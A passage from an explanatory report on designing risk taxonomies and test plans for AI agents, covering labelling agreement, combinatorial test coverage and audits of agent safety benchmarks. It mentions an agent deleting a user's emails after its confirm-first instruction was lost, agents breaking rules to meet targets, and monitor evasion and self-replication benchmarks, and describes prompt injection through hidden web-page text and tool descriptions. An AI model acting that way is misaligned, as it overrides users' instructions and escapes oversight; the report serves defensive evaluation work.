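| AgentDoG 1.5, unified 4B version | 24.1% | 9.5% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| Random choice among the categories | 12.5% | 7.1% | 10.0% |

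The comparison between GPT-5.4 and the students is a little unfair because the model's prompt template required exactly one category in each facet without including the rule for choosing a primary label, which the students had. But some of the errors were plain mistakes. In one trajectory, a tool's description contained the malicious instructions. All four models tested classified the run as unsafe, but most attributed the risk to the user or to unreliable information.

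*AgentDoG 1.5*, from May 2026, describes small models trained for this work, the best of which more than doubled GPT-5.4's score in every facet. But their training data came from the same kind of generator as the benchmark, so they may do less well on real incidents. The unified version, which gives both verdicts and labels, had the most accurate verdicts of these models on ATBench, at 78.4%, but the least accurate labels. A company therefore can't assume that a model with good verdicts also gives good labels.

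*RePolicy* (2026), a later paper that develops safeguards for agents, uses ATBench's verdicts but not the three facets. Newer models have done much better with other sets of categories, though. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a test of diagnosing agents' failures from their logs, GPT-5.5 scored 79.9% and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.7% on naming the type of fault (measured by F1, averaged over the types), while Qwen 3.7 Max scored 39.8%. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which used the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository as its risk types, reports a kappa of 0.92 between an automated coder and a human on 100 public incidents.

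Training on labelled examples also seems to help. In *RecordRoute* (2026), a general open model scored 14.05% on identifying what went wrong in an agent's run, while a system trained on labelled failures scored 70.05%.

Models may be able to label failures despite the low ATBench scores, but results vary so much between models and taxonomies that the company has to test its chosen model on its own pilot cases, one facet at a time. A sensible standard is to let the model label a facet alone only if it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another.

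The company should also check which mistakes the model makes. A model that labels the source correctly in 75 of 100 incidents may still give misleading totals if most of its errors move incidents from malicious tools to malicious users. Labelling more incidents won't help, because the same error will recur. Matching labels from two models aren't enough either, since both models may have the same bias.

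### Distinct definitions and missing categories

A builder can test some properties of a taxonomy without asking people to label anything. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues did this for a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work. They had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks and added 233 real incidents and documented failures. They then extended an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks until it covered them all, ending with 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

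To check that the definitions were distinct, they measured how similar each pair of categories was on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.01 for vocabulary and 0.24 for meaning, which they estimated with a model that turns texts into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Measuring similarity is a quick way to find duplicates, but the average can hide them. Fifteen categories form 105 pairs, so if one pair were identical and the other 104 were completely different, the average would still be about 0.01. A builder should read the most similar pairs instead of relying on the average.

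Categories with distinct definitions can also apply to the same incident, and the similarity test can't detect this. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, the incident fits both "erroneous actions" and "financial losses". These are two of the 15 categories, and they belong in separate facets.

La Malfa and colleagues also checked whether ten existing classifications covered each of their categories fully, partially or not at all. Nine fully covered discriminatory outcomes. Only two fully covered erroneous actions, and none fully covered operational or strategic failures, so the new taxonomy evidently adds something for employers.

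However, this comparison runs in only one direction, so it would not reveal a risk that all ten classifications include and the new one leaves out. For example, none of the 15 main categories has privacy in its name, so a company with our office agent would want to know where a leak of customer records belongs. Looking for each category from the older classifications in the new taxonomy would help answer that.

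Finally, 26 workers each classified five scenarios with the new taxonomy and two others. They rated the new one 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use and found a fitting category in it 97.7% of the time, against 5.46 and 96.2% for the taxonomy it extends. The differences are small, and the paper's main text doesn't report how often two workers chose the same category for the same scenario, which is the most important missing result for a team that wants to count failures.

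The third taxonomy was the MIT AI Risk Repository's list of domains. Workers put 52% of the scenarios into a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues argue that this concentration made the list look easy to use although its categories didn't match the risks well. The workers may have classified the scenarios correctly, since many were about agents making mistakes, but a category that contains half the cases is little help in deciding what to fix.

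### Agreement on a poor category

People can agree almost perfectly on a category that is useless or wrong. As Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers may share a prejudice. Consistent labels are necessary but not sufficient for a taxonomy to describe failures accurately.

Suppose the company defines "malicious user instruction" as any user request that leads to a leak. Annotators could apply this definition with a kappa of 1 and all wrongly blame the employee who asked for a summary of delivery terms. The company might then retrain its staff and leave the agent vulnerable to web pages with hidden text. Adding annotators who use the same definition would make the mistake look better supported without correcting it.

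Before adopting the taxonomy, the company should show some labelled cases to the people who will act on them. For instance, the data-breach officer can check whether the privacy label picks out the incidents that require a notice to customers. If it doesn't, the officer might reject the category, even if every annotator agreed on which cases belong in it.

A category with low agreement can still be worth keeping. If the company cares a lot about whether an agent misled an employee, it can keep that category, have two people label every possible case, and report how often they disagreed.

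## Planning tests across combinations of facets

Once annotators can apply the categories, the company must decide which test cases to write. Testing one category at a time misses failures that occur only when categories combine, but there are usually too many combinations to test them all.

ATBench's three facets have 8, 14 and 10 categories, which make 1,120 possible combinations. Its 497 unsafe trajectories can cover at most 497 of them, or 44%. If software picked each trajectory's combination at random, with equal chances, some combinations would repeat, and the trajectories would cover only about 400.

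Each new facet multiplies the number of cells. Suppose the company adds a facet for the agent's access, with five settings that run from reading public web pages to sending email without approval. The number of categories rises only from 32 to 37, but the number of cells rises to 5,600, and 497 cases could reach no more than 9% of them. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *STELLAR* that eight features with five values each make over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test.

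ATBench generates whole trajectories, so it can target any cell. When the company tests its own agent, it can hide text in a web page and put customer records within reach, but the failure mode depends on what the agent then does. For the company, a planned cell is therefore a scenario meant to elicit a particular failure, and the labels assigned after the run may differ from the planned ones.

### Removing impossible combinations

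The first way to reduce the number of cells is to drop those that can't occur. Fritz Zwicky's method of morphological analysis does this by listing every combination of a problem's parts and then discarding the inconsistent ones. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains the discarding step in detail.

The planner judges pairs of categories instead of whole cells. If two categories can't occur together, no cell that contains both can occur either. For facets with v₁, v₂, …, vₖ categories, the number of pairs is the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two facets. ATBench's facets have

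8 × 14 + 8 × 10 + 14 × 10 = 332 pairs.

The company can check 1,120 cells with 332 judgements about pairs. Ruling out one pair of a source and a failure mode removes ten cells, one for each harm. Adding the access facet would raise the totals to 5,600 cells and 492 judgements. Some cells will still be absurd even though every pair in them is possible, and the company will discover these when somebody tries to write the test.

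The planner first checks whether each two facets constrain each other directly. Almost any risk source can lead to almost any harm, so the company could skip checking those 80 pairs of source and harm. For the other facets, it goes through the pairs one at a time, marks each as possible, doubtful or impossible, and writes down the reason. Ritchey warns that beginners tend to find incompatibilities everywhere and so rule out combinations that could happen.

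Evaluators may strike out a pair for logical, empirical or normative reasons. A pair is logically contradictory when the definitions rule it out. For example, if an employee approved a particular email, sending it can't be an "unconfirmed action". Logical contradictions are the safest reason to strike out a pair, because no change in technology will affect them.

Empirical reasons for ruling out a combination depend on what people know about the world. Ritchey's example is a plan for reducing disasters, in which "earthquake" can't be paired with "prevent the hazard", or "at least not yet". The company might rule out physical harm for every action by the office agent because the agent has only email, a database and a browser. But this would overlook harm that the agent's actions cause indirectly. If the agent emails a customer's address to a stalker, for example, the stalker could physically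 hurt the customer.

Normative reasons, which concern what people ought to do, are a poor basis for dropping a test. Ritchey describes a planning exercise in which Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving specialised equipment to crews who weren't trained to use it. They knew it was possible but thought it bad policy. Ruling it out makes sense when designing a rescue service, but an evaluator should keep such combinations, because a crew with equipment it can't use might cause an accident.

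In *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), Ritchey reports that this assessment can shrink a typical set of combinations by 90% or 99%. A cut that large in a risk taxonomy should make a reviewer suspicious. Sorokin and colleagues removed incompatible features from their tests of a car's navigation assistant, such as a type of food in a request for a repair shop. But they removed none from their safety tests, because they saw no clear conflicts they could exclude without introducing bias.

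A pair marked "impossible" may also be impossible only for today's systems. In 2020 an evaluator could reasonably have ruled out the combination of a language model under test and damage to another company's computers, but the break-in at Hugging Face that Domino and Weedon discuss involved both. Ritchey suggests flagging a pair as a "wild card" if emerging technology might make it possible. The company could also record what would have to change, such as "impossible until the agent can make payments", and reconsider the pair when someone connects the agent to the bank.

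### Covering every category, pair or cell

The company next decides how thoroughly to cover the cells that remain. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a set of tests, where t is the number of factors in each combination. For ATBench's three facets, full coverage at t = 1 includes every category, at t = 2 every pair of categories from different facets, and at t = 3 every cell. Because only valid combinations count, a planner can raise the coverage figure by declaring more combinations impossible, which is another reason to keep the written explanations.

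Covering every category takes only 14 tests, since each test includes one category from each facet and the largest facet has 14. Covering every cell takes 1,120. The usual compromise is to cover every pair of categories from different facets, which software testers do with a covering array. This is a table in which each row is a test, each column is a factor, and every combination of values from any t columns (two, for pairs) appears at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to build and use covering arrays.

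The smallest useful example has three facets with two categories each. These make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells and 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 pairs. Four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden text in a web page | Tool misuse | Privacy |
| 2 | Hidden text in a web page | Unconfirmed action | Financial |
| 3 | Malicious user | Tool misuse | Financial |
| 4 | Malicious user | Unconfirmed action | Privacy |

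Each test contains three pairs, so the four tests contain 12, and every pair appears exactly once. Hidden text, for instance, appears with both failure modes and both harms. But the array leaves out four cells. In one, hidden text makes the agent send private records without asking anyone, which matters a great deal to managers deciding whether the agent may send email without approval.

For ATBench's full facets, the minimum is 140 tests, because there are 14 × 10 = 140 pairs of a failure mode and a harm and each test can contain only one of them. The same 140 tests can also cover the 192 pairs that include a source. One way to do this is to number the failure modes from 0 to 13, the harms from 0 to 9 and the sources from 0 to 7. Each pair of a failure mode and a harm then gets one test, which uses the source whose number is the last digit of their sum. If the last digit is 8 or 9, the test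 can use any source. Each failure mode appears with every source because the ten harms produce all ten last digits. Each harm does too, because the 14 failure modes also produce all ten.

Adding the access facet multiplies the number of cells by five, but 140 tests can still cover every pair of values if they are arranged more carefully. The savings grow with the number of factors. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues show that 13 tests cover every combination of any three settings.

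ACTS, a free NIST program, generates large arrays automatically. It leaves out combinations the user marks as impossible and can cover some factors more thoroughly than others. For example, the company could ask for every combination of source, failure mode and access, but only pairs elsewhere. That would take at least 8 × 14 × 5 = 560 tests.

### From software faults to AI failures

The case for testing pairs is partly empirical. Kuhn and colleagues collected studies of software failures and counted how many factors had to combine to trigger each failure.

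| Software | One factor | Two factors | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Web browser | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| Web server | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| NASA database | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Network security | 17% | 45% | 38% |

Depending on the software, between 32% and 83% of failures occurred only when two or more factors combined, so testing one factor at a time would have missed many of them. No failure in these studies required a combination of more than six. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs of factors may miss 10% to 40% or more of faults, which they consider too many for critical software.

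They suggest that failures involve few factors because programs rarely combine many conditions. In the flight software they examined, 94% of the branching conditions contained at most two variables. A typical fault sits in a branch that runs only if, say, pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, and one test with those values will usually expose it. A language model doesn't choose its answers through branches like these. It may resist a hidden instruction once and then obey it when it is worded slightly differently, so passing one test is much weaker evidence that the model can handle that combination.

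Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, found many failures of this kind in models that answer questions about images. They blurred or otherwise degraded the image, added typing errors or made similar changes to the question, and then combined the two types of change in 400 ways for each question. Two Qwen models passed all 40 single changes on several hundred questions. On 26% to 29% of those questions, the models still failed at least one combination, though they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests overall.

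They also compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. For the two Qwen models, pairwise covering arrays found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, compared with about 43% for random choice, 65% to 68% for starting with the strongest changes, and about 80% for starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail. The models were small and the tests measured accuracy rather than safety, so these percentages may not apply to a modern agent.

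Sorokin and colleagues tested the safety of six language models with prompts written from 5,600 combinations of topic, style and small errors such as missing words. A method based on four-way combinations found about as many failures as random testing. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines the prompts that came closest to producing an unsafe answer, found failures at an average of 2.2 times the rate of the best other method. But on four of the six models, it found a narrower range of failures than random testing did.

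However, combinations may behave fairly predictably on average. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) used only tests with one or two changes to predict how well image and text classifiers would cope with three or four simultaneous changes, and its estimates of average accuracy were off by less than 7%. This is compatible with Wan and Wang's finding, because an estimate of the average can be accurate even when a quarter of the individual questions have a weak spot somewhere.

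A covering array therefore protects well against forgetting a combination, but it is a weak way to find failures. The company should use it as a minimum and choose further tests with other methods.

### Reaching a cell and measuring it

A single test covers a cell but gives little evidence of how often the agent fails there. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) built a safety test from 14 topics, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques. Its 1,260 prompts covered all 420 cells, with three prompts in each. If a model passes all three prompts in a cell, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 63%, by the same calculation as for an empty "other" category.

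The same design is much better for measuring single categories, because each topic has 90 prompts, each style 210 and each persuasion technique 252. Ninety prompts are enough to estimate a model's failure rate on a topic to within about 10 percentage points, but there are too few prompts to do the same for a topic in one particular style.

The rule of thumb for the size of categories, a margin of error of about 1/√n, is a rounded form of

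n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the failure rate and E the margin at 95% confidence. At p = 0.5, the worst case, a margin of 10 points takes 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 96.04, which rounds up to 97 cases. For ATBench's facets, the cost then depends heavily on what the evaluator wants to measure.

| Target | Tests to reach each one | Tests to measure each one within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Every category | 14 | 1,358 |
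| Every pair | 140 | 13,580 |
| Every cell | 1,120 | 108,640 |

Few companies will write 108,640 good scenarios, but 1,358 is realistic. If a company divides them equally among the 14 failure modes and balances the other facets too, each source will have about 170 cases, each harm about 136, and each pair of a failure mode and a harm nine or ten. A balanced set of this size can measure every category and cover every cell once, but the result for a single cell shouldn't be presented as a measurement.

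The cases have to be independent. If the company writes one malicious web page and rewords it 97 times, it will learn how the agent handles that page but little about indirect prompt injection in general. Wan and Wang had 1,500 questions but only 1,065 different images, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling images instead of questions.

A margin of 10 points is also too wide for rare failures. If an agent passes all 97 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, and an agent that meets 1,000 such situations a year could fail in 30 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The formula also becomes unreliable when failures are rare, because it relies on a bell-curve approximation. Arif and colleagues' condition for using the approximation requires more than 891 cases when the failure rate is 1%.

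### Spending the remaining tests

After the balanced set, the company should put its remaining tests where failures would matter most. A common approach is to multiply how often a situation is likely to arise by how much damage a failure would do, and to share out the tests in proportion. Suppose 200 tests remain for three situations:

| Situation | Times a year | Severity | Product | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
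| Two customers have the same name, and the agent could email the wrong one | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A false invoice arrives | 40 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Hidden text in a web page asks for the whole customer list | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The frequency of a situation has to come from the company's records or expert judgement, because tests measure only how often the agent fails once the situation has arisen.

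The gravest situation gets the fewest tests. If the agent passes all 20, it could still obey 14% of such web pages. The allocation also depends on the severity scale. Many companies rate severity from 1 to 5, and on that scale losing the whole customer list could score at most 5. Its product would fall to 2.5 and its share to about three tests, even though the danger is the same.

The frequencies of rare events are often rough guesses, and old data can make them worse. Ugarte and colleagues point to a safety dataset in which only 1 of 839 entries about drugs mentioned fentanyl, which they describe as the leading cause of drug deaths. A company that based its frequencies on such data would test mostly for past dangers.

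For serious situations, it is better to start from the failure rate the company could tolerate. If it wants to be 95% confident that the agent obeys fewer than 1% of pages asking for the customer list, it needs about 300 tests without a failure. It needs that many however rarely such pages appear, and it has only 200 left. It could write more tests, accept a weaker assurance, or stop giving the agent access to the whole list. Checking that the agent no longer has this access would take far fewer tests.

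The company also shouldn't test only the most aggressive version of each attack. Wan and Wang found that, of the questions the Qwen models passed under the 25 combinations of the strongest changes, the models failed 11% to 14% under some other combination. Similarly, a polite line of hidden text may succeed where an obvious command fails.

The company should hold some tests in reserve until the first results arrive. It can then write variations on the scenarios that caused failures, or begin with those that the previous version of the agent failed. In Wan and Wang's study, ten tests chosen from other models' failures found about 70% of the Qwen models' vulnerable questions, while ten of the strongest combinations found about 30%. The company chooses these follow-up tests because the agent is likely to fail them, so it should leave them out of its failure rates.

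## Finding gaps in existing evaluations

Good test scenarios take a lot of work to write, so the company should first find out what published benchmarks already test. In a coverage audit, the company sorts existing tests into a taxonomy's categories and looks for those with few or no tests.

### How to run a coverage audit

The auditor first settles the taxonomy and its definitions, and doesn't change them until they have coded every benchmark. They also record how they searched for benchmarks, because an empty category can mean either that no benchmark covers it or that the search missed one that does.

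The next step is to define coverage, since a benchmark can touch on a risk without measuring it. *AgentAtlas* (2026), which audits 15 agent benchmarks, uses a scale from 0 to 2 that works well for this. The examples show how it could apply to indirect prompt injection.

| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (primary) | The benchmark scores the risk directly | It reports how often the agent obeys hidden instructions |
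| 1 (incidental) | The tasks may involve the risk, but the benchmark doesn't isolate or score it | Some web pages contain hidden instructions, but the only result is an overall safety score |
| 0 (absent) | The benchmark doesn't test the risk | Every web page is harmless |

Another possible rule is to classify a benchmark by what its creators say they set out to test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that built ATBench) uses this rule. The two rules can give different answers. MobileSafetyBench has 250 tasks for agents that operate phones, and 50 of them involve indirect prompt injection. Li, Fung and colleagues count misuse as its only primary risk, but it would probably score 2 for injection on the AgentAtlas scale. A company that wants usable results should classify benchmarks by what they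 score.

The table should also include the number of independent test cases. ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet targets, has 40 scenarios, while PropensityBench, which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, has 5,874. Each counts as one benchmark, but a rate from 40 scenarios is uncertain by up to 16 percentage points.

Two people should then code each benchmark independently, using its test items rather than its abstract, and compare their codes as they would in a pilot. The auditor then makes a table that crosses the risk facet with a facet for how the test is done, such as how realistic the environment is, and keeps the rows that have no tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) lists contamination between customers as one way for personal data to leak, and leaves that slot visibly empty because the auditing firm behind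 the taxonomy has no test for it yet.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

Li, Fung and colleagues audited 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test how agents behave when they can take actions. Nine of their ten risk categories have primary coverage from at least three benchmarks. From that list alone, a reader could conclude that the field was in good shape.

They also coded each benchmark on six facets of method.

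| Facet | Categories and number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Where the pressure to misbehave comes from | Environment 13; other agents 9; incentives in the task 8; the agent's own tendencies 6; the user 4 |
| Realism of the environment | Sandboxed 34; containerised 4; live 1; emulated by a language model 1 |
| What the agent can use | A fixed set of tools 26; open-ended tools 7; autonomous planning with memory 6; text only 1 |
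| Scoring | Fixed rules 28; a language model as judge 7; a mixture 4; human-written rubrics 1 |
| What the score is about | Single actions 16; patterns of behaviour 11; outcomes 10; dispositions 3 |
| Treatment of usefulness | Ignored 24; reported separately 12; combined with safety in one score 3; unnecessary refusals measured 1 |

The last facet matters because an agent that refuses every request looks perfectly safe on the 24 benchmarks that don't measure usefulness.

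Crossing all six facets with the ten risks would produce 64,000 cells, far too many for 40 benchmarks, so it makes sense to cross risk with one facet at a time. The table below does this for realism, using the codes that Li, Fung and colleagues published for each benchmark. In an emulated environment, a language model simulates the tools. A sandboxed agent uses real or simulated tools in isolation, a containerised agent runs real software inside a sealed-off system, and a live agent works on real websites and services.

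| Risk (primary coverage) | Emulated | Sandboxed | Containerised | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the user | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool misuse | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Misaligned goals | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical and digital surroundings | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
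| Privacy | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 16 of these 40 cells contain a benchmark. (The 40 exclude the facet's fifth category, tests on pre-recorded logs, because those don't test an agent's behaviour.) A list of risks looks fully covered because one benchmark anywhere in a row is enough to count that risk as covered.

Multi-agent risk has the most benchmarks, and all nine are in a single cell. They cover collusion, fraud, leaks between agents and other dangers, but every one uses a sandbox and a fixed set of tools. The company may want its office agent to negotiate with suppliers' agents over real email, and none of the nine tests anything similar. Privacy has six benchmarks, but each tests privacy together with something else, such as injection or tool misuse.

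Robustness is the only risk that is not the main target of any benchmark. It includes behaving the same way when a request is reworded and keeping an early mistake from spreading through a long plan. Seven benchmarks cover it incidentally. If the auditors had counted those as full coverage, robustness would have appeared as well tested as memory.

Some empty cells should stay empty because the test would be reckless, such as testing on the live internet whether an agent can copy itself to other computers. Others are empty because the combination is impossible. In the table of risk by source of pressure, only 14 of 50 cells are filled, but indirect prompt injection comes from the environment by definition, so the other four cells in its row can never be filled. The auditor should exclude impossible cells before counting gaps, then ask which of the remaining empty cells are relevant to a decision.

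Some evidence suggests that realism changes results. OpenAgentSafety, which is containerised, reports unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks even when the user's request is harmless. In ToolEmu, which is emulated, the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. But the two used different tasks and models, so realism may explain only part of the difference. It could plausibly have some effect because a simple test environment could hide an agent's incompetence. WASP, the one live benchmark, reports that agents often resisted attacks only because they weren't competent enough to carry them out.

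The survey's first author assigned all the initial codes. Three language models then reviewed the risk codes and suggested no change to 99.1% of them, but Li, Fung and colleagues rightly say that this figure probably overstates reliability because the models could see the existing codes. Some codes are debatable, such as counting MCP-SafetyBench and RAS-Eval as sandboxed when the first uses real servers and the second can run real tools. Recoding both as containerised would still leave 16 cells filled, so the general picture doesn't depend on them.

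A smaller audit found the same pattern in attacks on language models. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) classifies attacks by target and technique in a grid of 24 cells. Three major benchmarks together fill six cells, or four if partial coverage doesn't count, and no two benchmarks share a cell. One of the three, HarmBench, includes 18 attack methods that span four techniques but all have the same target. Adding three more well-known benchmarks filled no new cells.

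### Whether benchmarks agree on the safest model

Gaps in coverage would matter less if benchmarks ranked models in the same order, because a result for one risk would help predict results for the others. Li, Fung and colleagues tested whether rankings agree, using twelve models and four benchmarks: AgentHarm for misuse, AgentDojo and InjecAgent for indirect prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench for misaligned goals.

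They measured agreement with Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models, and each model's ranks are added together. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. For m benchmarks and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Random rankings don't usually give 0, though, because some models come out ahead by luck. Their average W is 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks.

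The result was W = 0.10 (p = 0.94), meaning four random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench, but AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against it every time.

Some disagreement is expected, since refusing a malicious user and ignoring hidden text in a web page are different skills. The conflict between the two injection benchmarks is harder to explain. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. An audit would record primary coverage of the same risk for both benchmarks, but a company that ran only AgentDojo would reach the opposite conclusion from one that ran only InjecAgent.

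The test used only four of the 40 benchmarks and three of the ten risks. Llama 4 Maverick couldn't complete AgentHarm, so W covers eleven models. Ten of those scored zero on InjecAgent and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one case in 50, so that benchmark hardly distinguishes them. Many of the differences on AgentHarm are within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 4% and GLM-5.1 scored 12%, but their 95% intervals (1% to 13% and 6% to 24%) overlap.

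Ties and noise alone don't seem to explain the result. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing an average rank, gives about 0.19 with or without InjecAgent. Random rankings would average 0.25 with InjecAgent and 0.33 without it.

The result depends heavily on AgentDojo. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that its scores of 100% are genuine because models rank similarly across most of its simulated workplaces, but a scoring error that affected every workplace would produce the same consistency. If AgentDojo's scale were reversed, W would be about 0.56 and the four benchmarks would agree far more than expected by chance. There is no evidence that this happened, but someone should read a sample of the transcripts before relying on the finding. It is safer for the company to use at least two benchmarks for any risk it cares about and to investigate when they disagree.

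### What a zero means

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit against a legal framework. It took 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each of 194,955 benchmark questions with the ones it tests.

Hallucination, the tendency to state false information as fact, accounted for an average of 61.6% of each benchmark's questions. Unreliable performance came second, at 31.2%. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict between them.

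The abstract describes the 61.6% as a share of the questions relevant to regulation, but by the paper's own counts it is a share of all questions, averaged across six benchmarks that get equal weight despite their very different sizes. When the questions are pooled, the share is just over half.

The zeros are easier to misread because they come from only six benchmarks: MMLU, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, BBQ, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common falsehoods, and the other four test general knowledge and reasoning. We wouldn't expect such questions to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues chose the six mainly because large developers often report them, and they acknowledge that other safety tests exist. But this sample can't support their claim that there are "no established methods or early warning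 systems" for detecting self-improvement and automated AI research.

The survey by Li, Fung and colleagues includes six benchmarks on autonomy and control. RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication, such as copying a model's weights and obtaining computing power. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task while a monitor watches. The others test shutdown resistance, scheming, dangerous propensities and misaligned behaviour in realistic deployments. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) also found enough public benchmarks to rate 18 models on all four of the Code's main risks, including loss of control. The zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* are therefore good evidence that widely reported general benchmarks provide little information about these dangers, but they don't show that there are no tests for them.

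Large question counts need to be interpreted as carefully as zeros. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of the questions on hallucination because the classifier treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, which it usually isn't. TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke false statements, supplied only 738. Similarly, most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intentions are about ethical theories from philosophy exams. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The headline figures would have been very different if they had coded primary and incidental coverage separately.

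They also grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks. Harmful manipulation had 88% coverage and loss of control had 0.4%. But they counted hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, so most of MMLU's exam questions counted towards the 88%. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Emmerson and colleagues first link benchmarks to particular harms, then link those harms to the Code's risks. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, though they accept that experts may still disagree about the links.

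The classifier may also miss questions in rare categories. It agreed well with expert coding on a sample of 597 questions, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, but these scores come mostly from common categories. A category with only five questions in the whole collection would probably not appear in the sample, so the validation can't show whether the classifier would recognise such questions. Anyone who reports that a category is empty should also search for it directly, by keyword or by hand.

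### Known risks and fixed prompts

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and asked whether benchmarks could find a risk that nobody had specified in advance, whereas audits usually check which risks a benchmark covers. They sorted the benchmarks by how aware people are of the risks being tested and how well they understand them.

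| What the benchmark can find | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, using triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| New versions of risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 | 16% |
| Problems that other fields know about but safety tests usually ignore | 5 | 2% |
| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 | 1% |

A typical benchmark in the first group sends a model a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and counts refusals. One in the second group repeatedly rewrites its prompts to find one that works. The third group includes tests of how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. Researchers have studied this for years, but usually not as a safety matter.

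The exact shares are uncertain, and Yu and colleagues call their numbers indicative. They stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, so the 210 are not a complete count or a random sample. The boundary between the first two groups is also blurred, since a new jailbreak discovered by a benchmark can later be published as a fixed prompt.

The company needs to repeat the same tests to know whether a new version of its agent is safer than the old one, so a high share of fixed tests isn't a fault in itself. The danger is that the company will treat a good score on them as evidence about anything they don't test. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks list the risks they leave out, so many users will have to work those out for themselves.

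### Risks missing from the taxonomy

An audit against a taxonomy can't reveal a risk that the taxonomy omits, because the table has no row for it. Omitting a risk can even raise the coverage figure. In the survey of agent benchmarks, nine of ten risks have primary coverage, or 90%. Deleting robustness, the one exception, from the list would raise that to 100% without any new tests.

The easiest way to look for missing rows is to compare the taxonomy with others. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map their taxonomy to 18 outside frameworks and record how closely the categories match. Their category for leaks of personal data, for example, exactly matches one in the MIT repository but only narrowly matches the EU AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks. If a category in another framework has no match, the taxonomy may be missing a row. The company should compare its list with at least one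 other in this way and record a reason for each category it leaves out.

However, comparison only reveals risks that somebody has already named. Taxonomies also borrow from one another, so if ten omit the same risk, that doesn't mean ten groups independently judged it unimportant. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the major AI regulations were written before agents were in common use, so a taxonomy based on them could easily miss problems specific to agents.

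Incident records can supply risks that no framework contains. Li, Fung and colleagues describe one that arises because an agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working context. During a long task, it has to summarise what came before, and the summary may leave out a safety instruction. They cite a user who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete emails from her inbox. If the office agent's instructions require approval for every email, it could lose that rule during a long task even if nobody attacks it.

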